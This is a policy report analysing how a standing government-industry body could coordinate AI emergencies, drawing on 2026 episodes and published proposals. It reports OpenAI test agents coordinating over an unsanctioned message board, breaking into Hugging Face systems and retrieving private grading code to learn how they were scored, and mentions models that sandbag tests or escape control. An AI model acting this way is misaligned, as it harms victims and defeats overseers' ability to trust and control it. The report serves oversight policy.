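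Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. A week passed between the end of the break-in and OpenAI's call. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, reported that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint.

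The two companies handled most of what followed between themselves. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work, contributed to Hugging Face's review, and contacted the owners of four other services where agents had used exposed login details. In its July statement and updates, OpenAI (2026) named several outside advisers but no government agency that it had notified. The public record does not show whether OpenAI told CISA or what the FBI did with Hugging Face's report.

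OpenAI also chose who would investigate. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the break-in, and asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to assess the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. A company might not have volunteered findings this revealing, and METR published them within weeks. But METR was involved because OpenAI had invited it, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j for the government, had no members left to carry out a similar investigation.

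OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. In early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The company has promised to centralise its incident response. California has since sued it over the break-in.

This is the episode where a body like the JCDC would most plausibly have made a difference. If Hugging Face had shared a private channel with the security staff of every frontier developer, it could have posted the intruder's internet addresses and methods there on 13 July, as companies did with Log4j. Those are ordinary cyber threat indicators, so the 2015 law would have covered them. Tom's Hardware reported that Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a criminal could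 sell. A developer running a hacking test might have recognised that behaviour quickly and checked its own records.

The week could then have shrunk to a day or two. Hugging Face's staff could have stopped wondering whether a hostile government was behind the attack, and the other four services would probably have heard sooner. OpenAI might also have halted its tests before 19 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that on that day five agents ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

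A private message might not have alerted OpenAI any sooner, because the people reading it would not have known what the agents had been doing since May. Hugging Face publicly described the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took another four days to connect that description with its own test. A private channel would still have helped by carrying details that Hugging Face couldn't safely publish, and by getting a direct question to a named person at each developer. It would not have prevented the break-in, because only OpenAI knew about the earlier alarms, and its staff had judged them manageable.

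### The cryptography disclosure, December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the private talks had begun in the summer and lasted for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements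 with the center, which probably made the talks easier to start.

The National Security Agency then asked the companies to stop. Anthropic has held off on such research since October and Google since November, and OpenAI has paused too, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. As far as is publicly known, no law forced them to. Because the request came from a federal agency, the rivals didn't need an agreement with each other, which might have raised antitrust problems.

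The agency has since proposed stricter rules, under which people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies would need security clearances and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

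A remedy also already existed in December. NIST had issued standards for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers and is not affected by the new weaknesses. In June, Trump had signed a separate order, Executive Order 14412, to speed up the move to those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. In Britain, about 70% of internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

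Communication with the public went much worse. On 30 November, Anthropic published unrelated research on the mathematics behind the new standards, after showing it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning was about Anthropic's paper.

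On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but concerned different algorithms from Anthropic's research and posed no immediate threat. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed two days later that the discovery and Anthropic's research were unrelated.

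Meanwhile, other people guessed. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, advised everyone to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. A former National Security Agency official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and that NIST had published one short statement that named no algorithms. The companies had told NIST's own testing center months earlier. Johnson (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

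The companies and the government still have not named the algorithms, explained the methods or given the dates of discovery. The public also does not know how close anyone is to a practical attack, or whether the National Security Agency, whose job includes breaking codes, already knew of the weaknesses.

Secrecy was reasonable here, since a published method would help attackers long before everyone could switch. Anthropic had handled an easier case openly in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two algorithms in detail. That case was easier because neither attack affected any system in use.

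A JCDC-like body would probably have added little in the secret phase. A few officials and researchers kept the matter quiet for months, and telling 300 member organisations would have risked a leak for no clear benefit. It could have helped with the announcement. According to VandeHei, the National Security Agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies had anticipated. But Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice the same day, so someone had coordinated the endorsements.

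A small group with a rehearsed plan might have gone further by agreeing on a date, preparing an answer to the obvious question about Anthropic's paper, and briefing the browser makers and banks whose customers would ask whether their accounts were safe. A civilian agency might also have been better placed to make the announcement. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on encryption because many cryptographers distrust the National Security Agency. But some speculation was unavoidable once officials decided to announce a weakness without naming it, and no coordinating body would have had the power to overrule them.

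### Contacts, compulsion and preparation

Officials and developers mixed their methods in most of these episodes, but in different proportions.

| Episode | Personal contacts | Legal compulsion | Arrangements made in advance | What a JCDC-like body might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Main method: calls, meetings and case-by-case requests | None over the early rollout | Anthropic's own plan for limited access | Which defenders got to prepare, especially small utilities |
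| Withdrawal order | No public record of talks beforehand | Main method: an export control order | None visible; the voluntary scheme was unfinished | How many defenders lost access, if Commerce wanted advice |
| Hugging Face | Direct contact between the companies, but only after a week | None during the response; a state lawsuit later | Ordinary security procedures at each company | How soon the victim learned whose agents they were |
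| Cryptography | Private talks over several months | None publicly known; formal rules possible | Testing agreements, new encryption standards and a migration already under way | How clearly the public heard about it |

Coordination through personal contacts worked best for people who already had them. The National Security Agency had access to Mythos while the agency responsible for helping power companies did not, and no public account suggests that anyone decided the NSA should get it first. Calls between chief executives and the White House also need staff to act on them. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time" unless people follow up, turn the talks into policy and ask operators how it would work in practice. CISA used to supply many of the staff who did this work.

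Compulsion was the fastest method. Anthropic switched off both models on the day of the order, whereas the Hugging Face case took a week just to reach the right company. But the order fitted the problem poorly, because the export rules let Commerce restrict foreigners and gave it no obvious way to exempt defenders. Compulsion also depended on officials knowing which company to order. In the week after 13 July, no government agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop its test, because none is known to have realised that OpenAI was involved.

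Preparation had the best record, though the evidence comes mostly from the cryptography case. The companies knew where to report and everyone knew the remedy, which was also true of Log4j once Apache had released its patch. Nobody seems to have prepared the announcement. The developers also had the least to lose commercially in the cryptography case, because they agreed to pause a line of research and could go on selling their models, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw its newest products in June.

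Four episodes are too few to prove much, and any account of what another body would have done is a guess. The JCDC is particularly good at passing information from one company to another that doesn't know it needs it. That would have helped water utilities in April and Hugging Face in July. It was much less relevant in June, when a cabinet secretary had already decided, and during the months when a handful of people were keeping a secret about encryption.

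## Does what worked in cyber defence carry over to AI developers?

The JCDC's methods suit AI developers fairly well when a model finds flaws in other companies' software. They work much less well when the developer's own model is doing the damage, or when the safest course is to hold back a product.

People who have compared AI incidents with cyber incidents disagree about how much is new. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that applying existing cybersecurity reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Lucas took part in a JCDC exercise on AI and had nearly the opposite first impression, described in the blog post *Thoughts*. Lucas sees AI as a technique that other fields are adopting, and thinks those fields' existing ways of sharing information are robust enough to adapt.

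For attacks on AI systems, Lucas seems closer to the truth. CISA's checklist, for example, suits the theft of an access key well. Incidents differ more from those in cybersecurity, and from the attacks CISA built the JCDC to deal with, when an AI system causes the harm. Raunak and Cihon call the system the "subject" of such an incident instead of its "object".

### The case for copying the JCDC

People who already know each other don't have to decide whether to believe a stranger. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, looked at nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, and found that all three fields settle in advance who has to notify whom. For example, governments must report serious outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators also share a standard vocabulary for accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during one. Frontier developers'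 safety policies mostly cover what each company will do on its own. Mengesha expects that in a crisis, developers would have some of the most important conversations for the first time.

A single place to call would also help. An engineer who finds something alarming on a Saturday probably can't reach anyone in government, whereas a chief executive who already talks to senior officials can. In April 2026, for example, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned the heads of large AI and technology companies about model security, although the vice president's office had no formal role in the matter, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

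On paper, the Super Intelligence Force now has this job. Trump said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies and infrastructure organisations (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). But it may be hard to get other agencies to accept its lead. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former homeland security official Matt Hayden predicted a turf war over any attempt to name one lead agency for AI security.

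Joint plans are worth writing only if people have some idea what is coming. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the latest models' hacking abilities continued a trend nearly two years old and "should not have come as a surprise". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that existing response plans don't fit the need well, and calls for exercises on events such as model theft and for separate playbooks for developers, their customers and regulators.

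The best argument for using the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a model is that AI developers know things the government doesn't. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, points out that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. The gap is larger than in cyber defence because an unreleased AI model may exist only on its developer's computers.

Frontier developers are also few. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system for warning the government about dangerous abilities, and predicts that most early reports would come from five to ten companies. People from ten companies can learn each other's names and fit on one call, which the JCDC's 300-odd members can't. Frontier developers also share some interests. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 companies that signed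 an open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered cyber defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Signing a letter takes little effort, though, so this is only weak evidence that they would cooperate if it required them to give something up.

The small number of AI developers only partly solves the JCDC's membership problem. Ten companies may know what the models can do, but thousands of utilities, hospitals and software makers would have to act on that knowledge. If one leading developer stays out, the others may not know what its model can do.

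### The Log4j conditions in three AI emergencies

Four conditions made it fairly easy to cooperate on Log4j. Few of them would hold fully in an AI emergency.

| Condition during Log4j | A model finds flaws faster than people can fix them | A model acts outside its developer's control | Someone steals a dangerous model, or is about to release one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was public, so members could discuss it freely | No. At first only the developer knows, and attackers could use every unpatched flaw. | Partly. The victim may announce a break-in, but only the developer has the records that explain it. | Theft: no, because publicity could attract buyers for the files. Release: only if the developer has announced its plans and what the model can do. |
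| A remedy existed and everyone accepted it | Partly. Companies can patch each flaw, but no patch stops the model from finding more. | Partly. The developer should stop the model, but people may disagree about when it can safely restart. | Theft: no, because nobody can recall copied files. Release: no, because the developer may not agree that it should wait. |
| Members wanted the same outcome, and none had to defend its own product | Mostly. Nearly every member runs some of the flawed software, though its makers have to admit the flaws. | No. The victim may sue the developer, and both could be members. | Theft: mostly, because every developer fears thieves. Release: no, because rivals gain from a delay. |
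| No member had to stop selling its main product | Partly. Patching costs no sales, but the developer may have to delay the model while others patch. | Usually. Pausing a test is cheap, unless customers already use the same model. | Theft: yes, because the developer can keep selling access to its own copy. Release: no, because delay is the remedy. |

A model that finds software flaws in bulk is the case most like Log4j, and a planned release is the least like it. Theft poses a different problem, because the members would probably cooperate willingly but might have little left to do.

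Secrecy may matter more than the table suggests. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders can get ahead of a dangerous ability only if attackers don't yet know about it, or know but can't get a model that has it. If the model might escape, the developer also needs security strong enough to contain it. So defenders would have to do much of their best work before the public knew anything, and the JCDC had no part in that stage of the Log4j emergency. A better precedent is the password-tool flaw of 2021, which Palo Alto Networks shared through the JCDC before publishing its report, although that was one company sharing details of someone else's attack.

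Mengesha argues that coordination on AI should be harder than in older fields because AI harms don't fall into neat categories, they may be too fast and severe for institutions to learn from early mistakes, and nobody has had decades to build trust. The last reason is perhaps the weakest, since the JCDC was only four months old when it responded to the Log4j vulnerability. But many of its members' staff had known each other for years through the security profession. Developers' security teams belong to that profession too, while the people who test models for dangerous abilities often come from other fields.

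### When the developer is the source of the danger

No member of the JCDC was to blame for Log4j, but if a developer's model broke into a hospital's network, the developer would be the likely defendant in any legal case. It would also be the main source of evidence about what happened and the only party able to switch the model off.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the response to an AI incident as led mainly by the "affected developer's" own technical, legal and security teams. That makes sense when intruders have attacked the developer, but when the developer's own model is the intruder, it lets the company decide what its victim learns and when. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realised that its agents were responsible, but a less scrupulous company could have waited.

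Microsoft and Cisco regularly find serious flaws in their own products and still work with CISA to fix them. But such flaws usually do no damage until an attacker exploits them, so the company and the government have a common enemy. When an AI model breaks into a network by itself, there may be no such attacker.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes sending reports to working groups independent of the developer that submitted them. Developers' technical staff could serve in rotation but would have to step aside in some cases, and Mehta thinks independence matters most when a developer may have lost control of a model. This seems right, but a group couldn't exclude the developer completely, because it would need the developer's records and engineers to understand what happened.

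Independent reviewers can't review an incident they never hear about. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes making reporting compulsory. Before releasing a model, a developer would set out why it does not threaten national security, and would then have to report any event that weakened that argument to the government within 24 hours. The rule would cover a misbehaving model even if there had been no attack. It would also make the partnership much more like regulation.

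The conflict of interest therefore limits the JCDC model in one kind of emergency, when a developer's own AI system escapes. A voluntary body could still warn other possible victims and help a victim trace the intruder, but it shouldn't be the only check on the developer's account of what went wrong.

### When the remedy is to hold a product back

A company that installed a patch during the Log4j response protected itself, though the work was tiring. A developer that delays a model bears most of the loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha therefore expects companies to free-ride, each hoping that another will slow down. They also have a reason to stay vague about what would make them stop, because a clear promise weakens their bargaining power with rivals and regulators.

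Developers may fail to cooperate even if they want to. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy, in which players contribute to a common effort to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know how close the catastrophe is, cooperation collapses, even if they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Developers face a similar uncertainty because they don't know exactly which ability would be catastrophic.

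A voluntary body can ask companies for a delay, and they sometimes agree. Three agreed to pause code-breaking research at the National Security Agency's request, but they could keep selling their models during the pause. The voluntary testing scheme has the same weakness. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that if officials and a developer still disagree after 30 days, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, though it would risk legal and financial retaliation.

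Defenders of the JCDC model could reply that its members only supplied information, and that CISA used separate powers to give orders during Log4j. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly distinguishes judging whether an AI model is dangerous from having the authority to respond. Rasser thinks that in June the government lacked a trusted process for judging the danger and used a poorly suited power to respond. Anyone using that power in future would need reliable facts quickly, and a JCDC-like body could provide some of them.

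Some developers also accept that someone should be able to block a release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency to have that power from its first day, while Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

For a dangerous release, this objection means the JCDC model can't be a complete solution, because more trust and better meetings won't stop a developer who is determined to go ahead. The objection matters less for the other emergencies, because the first steps are usually to patch something, stop a test or warn a victim, and a developer has fewer reasons to refuse.

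### Secrets, and rivals in the same room

An attacker's internet address has little commercial value, so a security company loses little by giving it to a rival. But if a developer tells its competitors that a model can find 4,000 flaws in a weekend, they learn that this is possible and perhaps that they are behind. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that information about new abilities may be competitively sensitive "by default". That sensitivity also makes the antitrust question harder than it is for ordinary cyber threats.

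Lucas noticed at the JCDC exercise that a broad group can include a company's partners, customers, competitors and suppliers. A developer might be willing to tell its cloud provider about a break-in but not want a customer to know. Lucas supported the JCDC's AI work, but found it hard to define one set of sharing rules that would suit every participant, and suspected that companies saw more risk than benefit in sharing.

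The withdrawal order in June gave AI developers a new reason to be careful about showing rivals a weakness in their models, because a rival might report it directly to a cabinet secretary. According to Rasser, the order followed reports that Amazon's security researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Bessent. Commerce sent the order within about a day. Amazon may have been right to raise the alarm, and a body that discouraged such warnings would do more harm than good. But Amazon competes with Anthropic, and the public does not know whether anyone independent checked the finding.

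Reports can be designed to avoid much of this problem, because officials need to know what a model can do but not how it was built. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would keep a model's architecture, training data and training techniques out of the reports, and Mehta also wants reports that officials can act on without seeing trade secrets. Developers often advertise impressive abilities soon after finding them, so keeping those abilities secret is often valuable for only a few weeks.

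There is also some evidence that rival AI developers can share information. The Frontier Model Forum, whose sharing agreement limits how members may use the information, calls the first year's results "promising" and says sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security. This is the Forum's assessment of its own work, and it gives no examples. The Forum also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to regulatory penalties.

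National security secrets are harder to design around. A model might work out classified facts about nuclear weapons, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that the person testing it could then face criminal penalties for possessing them. An agency that wants to exploit a software flaw also has a reason to keep it secret and unpatched. Just Security notes that the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on classified systems, and that Anthropic was reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Companies in the JCDC already faced the possibility that an agency would keep a flaw secret, but this matters more when one model can find thousands of flaws.

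A joint body of government and AI developers could handle trade secrets with careful rules about what goes in a report. In some emergencies, though, state secrets would limit participation to a few people with security clearances and exclude most members.

### Could the companies capture it?

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. Companies have little reason to capture the JCDC, since it makes no rules and awards no contracts. They would have much more reason to capture a body that helped decide whether a model was safe to release, because a single favourable judgment could be worth billions of dollars. Such a body would also depend on a handful of companies for its information, and its staff might hope to work for them later.

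People can influence government policy from outside the joint body. The Brennan Center reports that David Sacks, who had already left his White House post on AI, helped persuade Trump to postpone the June executive order, and dropped his opposition after officials cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Some developers have also made large donations to Trump or related projects while seeking exemptions from regulation.

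Rasser, who wants Congress to create an independent review agency, replies that the present system is already captured. In June the outcome depended partly on which chief executive could reach which cabinet secretary, with no public written findings. Rasser argues that a formal agency must be less risky. This is probably too strong, because an agency would also give companies a permanent place to lobby. But it would at least leave records that Congress and the courts could examine.

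AI companies could also gain influence through funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no AI company's money should influence the standards that govern AI companies, though it would let them pay for shared testing tools. That conflicts with the industry-funded body that Hassabis wants. The Council has the better argument on standards, because under industry funding the companies would be paying for the definition of "safe" that they had to meet.

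Capture by politicians is just as worrying. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court when Commerce ordered the withdrawal, and administration allies denied any connection. A developer in such a dispute could reasonably fear that whatever it reported would be used against it.

These objections don't rule out a body that passes on warnings and rehearses responses, because it would have few favours to give. The danger grows if the same officials also approve releases. Separating those jobs would solve much of the problem, but it would slow coordination between the people who know most and the people who decide.

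### Can officials judge what they hear?

A developer's claim that its model is dangerous, or that it isn't, is harder to check than the Log4j flaw, which any competent engineer could check within hours. Several experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought existing tests could miss important risks, and some said that a test built for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's. If a developer and the evaluators it has hired disagree about how serious a result is, there is no clear way to settle it. Mehta adds that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

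The government has few people for this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. CISA has lost many of its experts on AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported, though Nick Andersen, its acting director, said it was ready for a leading role. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as part of an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who understand and can evaluate the models are often not the people with power.

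The Center could build on the more than 40 evaluations it has carried out and its agreements to test new models from five developers. Rasser thinks a good team could check one specific claim in 72 hours if it already had earlier results for comparison. Officials and infrastructure companies also know things that developers don't. For example, if a developer shows that its model can break into a certain kind of controller, a power company would know whether tampering with that controller could black out a city.

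The shortage of expertise is a reason to limit what such a body takes on at first. It could start with hacking, where government and industry already have people who can check each other's work. To handle biological dangers, it would need the health agencies. Models that escape human control are the hardest case, because no federal agency was clearly responsible for them in 2024. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggested creating a new team to handle them.

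## What would a standing body for AI emergencies need?

A standing body has permanent staff, members and plans before an emergency begins. The United States has none for AI emergencies in general. Gold Eagle comes closest, but it handles software flaws, not the models that find them. Several groups have published plans for something broader, and they mostly agree that one office should receive reports, call the right people and rehearse with them. They disagree about whether anyone should also be able to give orders.

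### The published proposals

Two detailed proposals date from 2024. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that Congress create a "coordinator" office to sort reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass each to a working group of agencies able to act on it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues propose an emergency unit, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, and auditors who work inside AI companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. In one of their scenarios, employees are alarmed by a new model but don't know whom to contact.

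Both proposals assumed that developers had to report some test results to the Commerce Department under President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, builds on the Trump administration's plans. It proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks, having officials, companies and non-profits rehearse together, and including AI companies in the planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. But Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that officials were still discussing that center and had no completion date.

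*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to work out what a standing body must be able to do. The method is to collect many different emergencies and identify what each would require of a government. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood instead and prepare for the top few. Britain did this with influenza and was badly prepared for Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. The researchers did the ratings themselves and call the numbers illustrative, but their first recommendation is sensible and would cost little. They recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis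 now and check that it already knows the people it would have to call.

After the break-ins of summer 2026, proposals moved towards compelling developers to act. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that defying an emergency shutdown order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

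Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further in some ways. It calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for legal powers that escalate from demanding information to limiting access to computing power. For emergencies, it proposes a coordinated place to send reports, secure channels, joint response protocols and exercises. Microsoft could more easily afford to comply than a small rival could, but it would still be accepting limits on its own products.

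| Idea | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One office for reports of dangerous abilities | Partly taken up: the Super Intelligence Force is building an incident reporting system |
| Compulsory incident reports | In force in California and the European Union; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Emergency unit with a staffed hotline | No public sign |
| Information-sharing centre that includes AI companies | Still a proposal |
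| A lead institution for each type of emergency | No public sign |
| Joint exercises | The JCDC held two in 2024; federal agencies now advise companies to hold drills |
| Power to slow or shut down a model | A bill in Congress |

### Legal basis and host agency

A president can create a body by executive order within weeks, as Trump did with Gold Eagle. But the next president can abolish it just as quickly, and no order can protect a company from lawsuits. Congress can provide that protection and give the body its own budget, but legislation is slow, as the stalled renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law shows.

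The government can start the work with an order and secure it with a statute. The statute should cover the parts that are easy to neglect. For example, Congress required the JCDC's office to plan, but not to keep anyone on duty at night.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* considered four hosts, and events since 2024 have changed the case for most of them.

- CISA has contacts across critical infrastructure and can hold private meetings with companies. But it is still recovering from the 2025 staff cuts.
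- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation understands the models and is not a regulator, so companies may speak more freely to it. But it is small and has little contact with, say, water utilities.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, received developers' reports under Biden's order. But it administers export controls, the power that Commerce used against Anthropic in June.
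- The Department of Energy has classified laboratories and expertise on nuclear risks, but software makers and hospitals would be unlikely to call it first.

OpenAI prefers the second option. Its 2026 paper, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, calls for strengthening the Center as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a new national centre. This would avoid existing agencies' past disputes, but it would also start without their contacts.

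The most practical arrangement is probably for the Center to assess models and CISA to contact the people who must act, with one duty desk serving both. Developers would then not have to work out which one to call in an emergency.

### Members and triggers

An AI body could start much smaller than the JCDC, with the five to ten leading developers, the relevant agencies and the big cloud companies that run the models. It could keep a list of others to call in, such as browser makers, the information-sharing centres for water and health, and independent evaluators. An invitation-only body is easier to keep secret than an open one, but more likely to miss a small company with a dangerous model.

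A fixed trigger, such as a certain score on a hacking test, is predictable, but people can argue about whether a model has reached it. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds already differ substantially. The other options are to let a duty officer decide, or to let any member call a meeting. A low threshold makes sense for calling a meeting, because a false alarm takes up only an afternoon of everyone's time, but an order to withhold a model needs a much higher one.

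Mengesha suggests that developers exchange their response plans in advance, including how they would decide what to do after a warning sign. The body would then know, for example, that one company's chief executive can delay a release alone while another's needs a board vote.

### Channels, clearances and legal cover

The JCDC mostly uses commercial messaging, which is secure enough for sharing an attacker's internet address but not a list of unpatched flaws. A company whose model is misbehaving also shouldn't discuss its response on systems the model may be able to read. OpenAI's agents, for example, took control of an internal service. The body therefore needs a channel separate from its members' ordinary networks, as well as phone numbers on paper.

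Some information will be classified, especially if an intelligence agency knows that another country has the same ability. The government can clear a few people at each developer in advance, grant access case by case, or keep as much as possible unclassified. Clearing people in advance is safest because getting a security clearance is slow.

Companies also need legal protection when they report dangerous AI abilities, and the 2015 law mostly doesn't provide it. Congress could extend that law to cover these reports or write a new one. Until then, the body could promise confidentiality by contract, though a contract with one agency would not stop a state from suing.

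Opinions differ on whether antitrust law hinders this kind of cooperation. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles a myth, because the antitrust agencies have accepted legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information for more than two decades. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that uncertainty is holding back cooperation between AI companies, and proposes a targeted bipartisan fix. The first view seems right for technical warnings but is much less reassuring for discussions of when to release a model, so the body should ask each developer about release timing separately.

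### Staff, exercises and review

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimated that its coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That might be enough to sort reports during office hours, but not to handle emergencies. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping three people on duty at once (a technical specialist, someone who knows the companies and someone who knows the agencies) would therefore take all 15 staff, leaving nobody to write plans.

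The body could borrow engineers from companies, who would bring current knowledge but also conflicts of interest. It could hire contractors, as the JCDC did until a contract lapsed and it lost most of them. A core of permanent federal staff is the safest option, if the government can pay enough to attract them.

Exercises should include the people who would make the final decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during an AI crisis. The JCDC's exercises brought together mainly technical and security staff. Neither kind of exercise tests whether an engineer's warning reaches a cabinet secretary in a usable form, so the body should sometimes combine the two. It could also test its duty desk with an unannounced call on a Sunday.

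Someone independent should investigate after an emergency. The company could choose the reviewer, as OpenAI chose METR, or the government could appoint a board like the Cyber Safety Review Board. To avoid that board's weaknesses, a replacement would need fixed terms for its members and a right to see records, both set out in statute.

### Allied governments

AI emergencies can cross borders, because flawed software runs in many countries and a model can copy itself to a data centre abroad. Allies can already warn the public together, as in the joint statement that NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported in June 2026. Responding together is harder, because each government has to know whom to call and what it may tell them. Microsoft wants every country to name a contact point and use common fields for describing an incident. Chatham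 House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends back-channels like the "red phones" of the Cold War.

The body could involve allies in ways ranging from telling them after the fact to having their staff work at the duty desk. Agreeing to call a few close allies early is more realistic, since Britain already receives some warnings through classified channels. CNAS (2025) also proposes discussing real-time response with adversaries. China has an obvious interest in knowing that a model has escaped onto its networks, but much less claim to a list of flaws that its spies could use.

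### A voluntary body, or one tied to an official with power?

A developer can refuse a purely voluntary body's request to delay a release. If an official with legal power backs the request, refusing has consequences, but the developer may share less information from the start.

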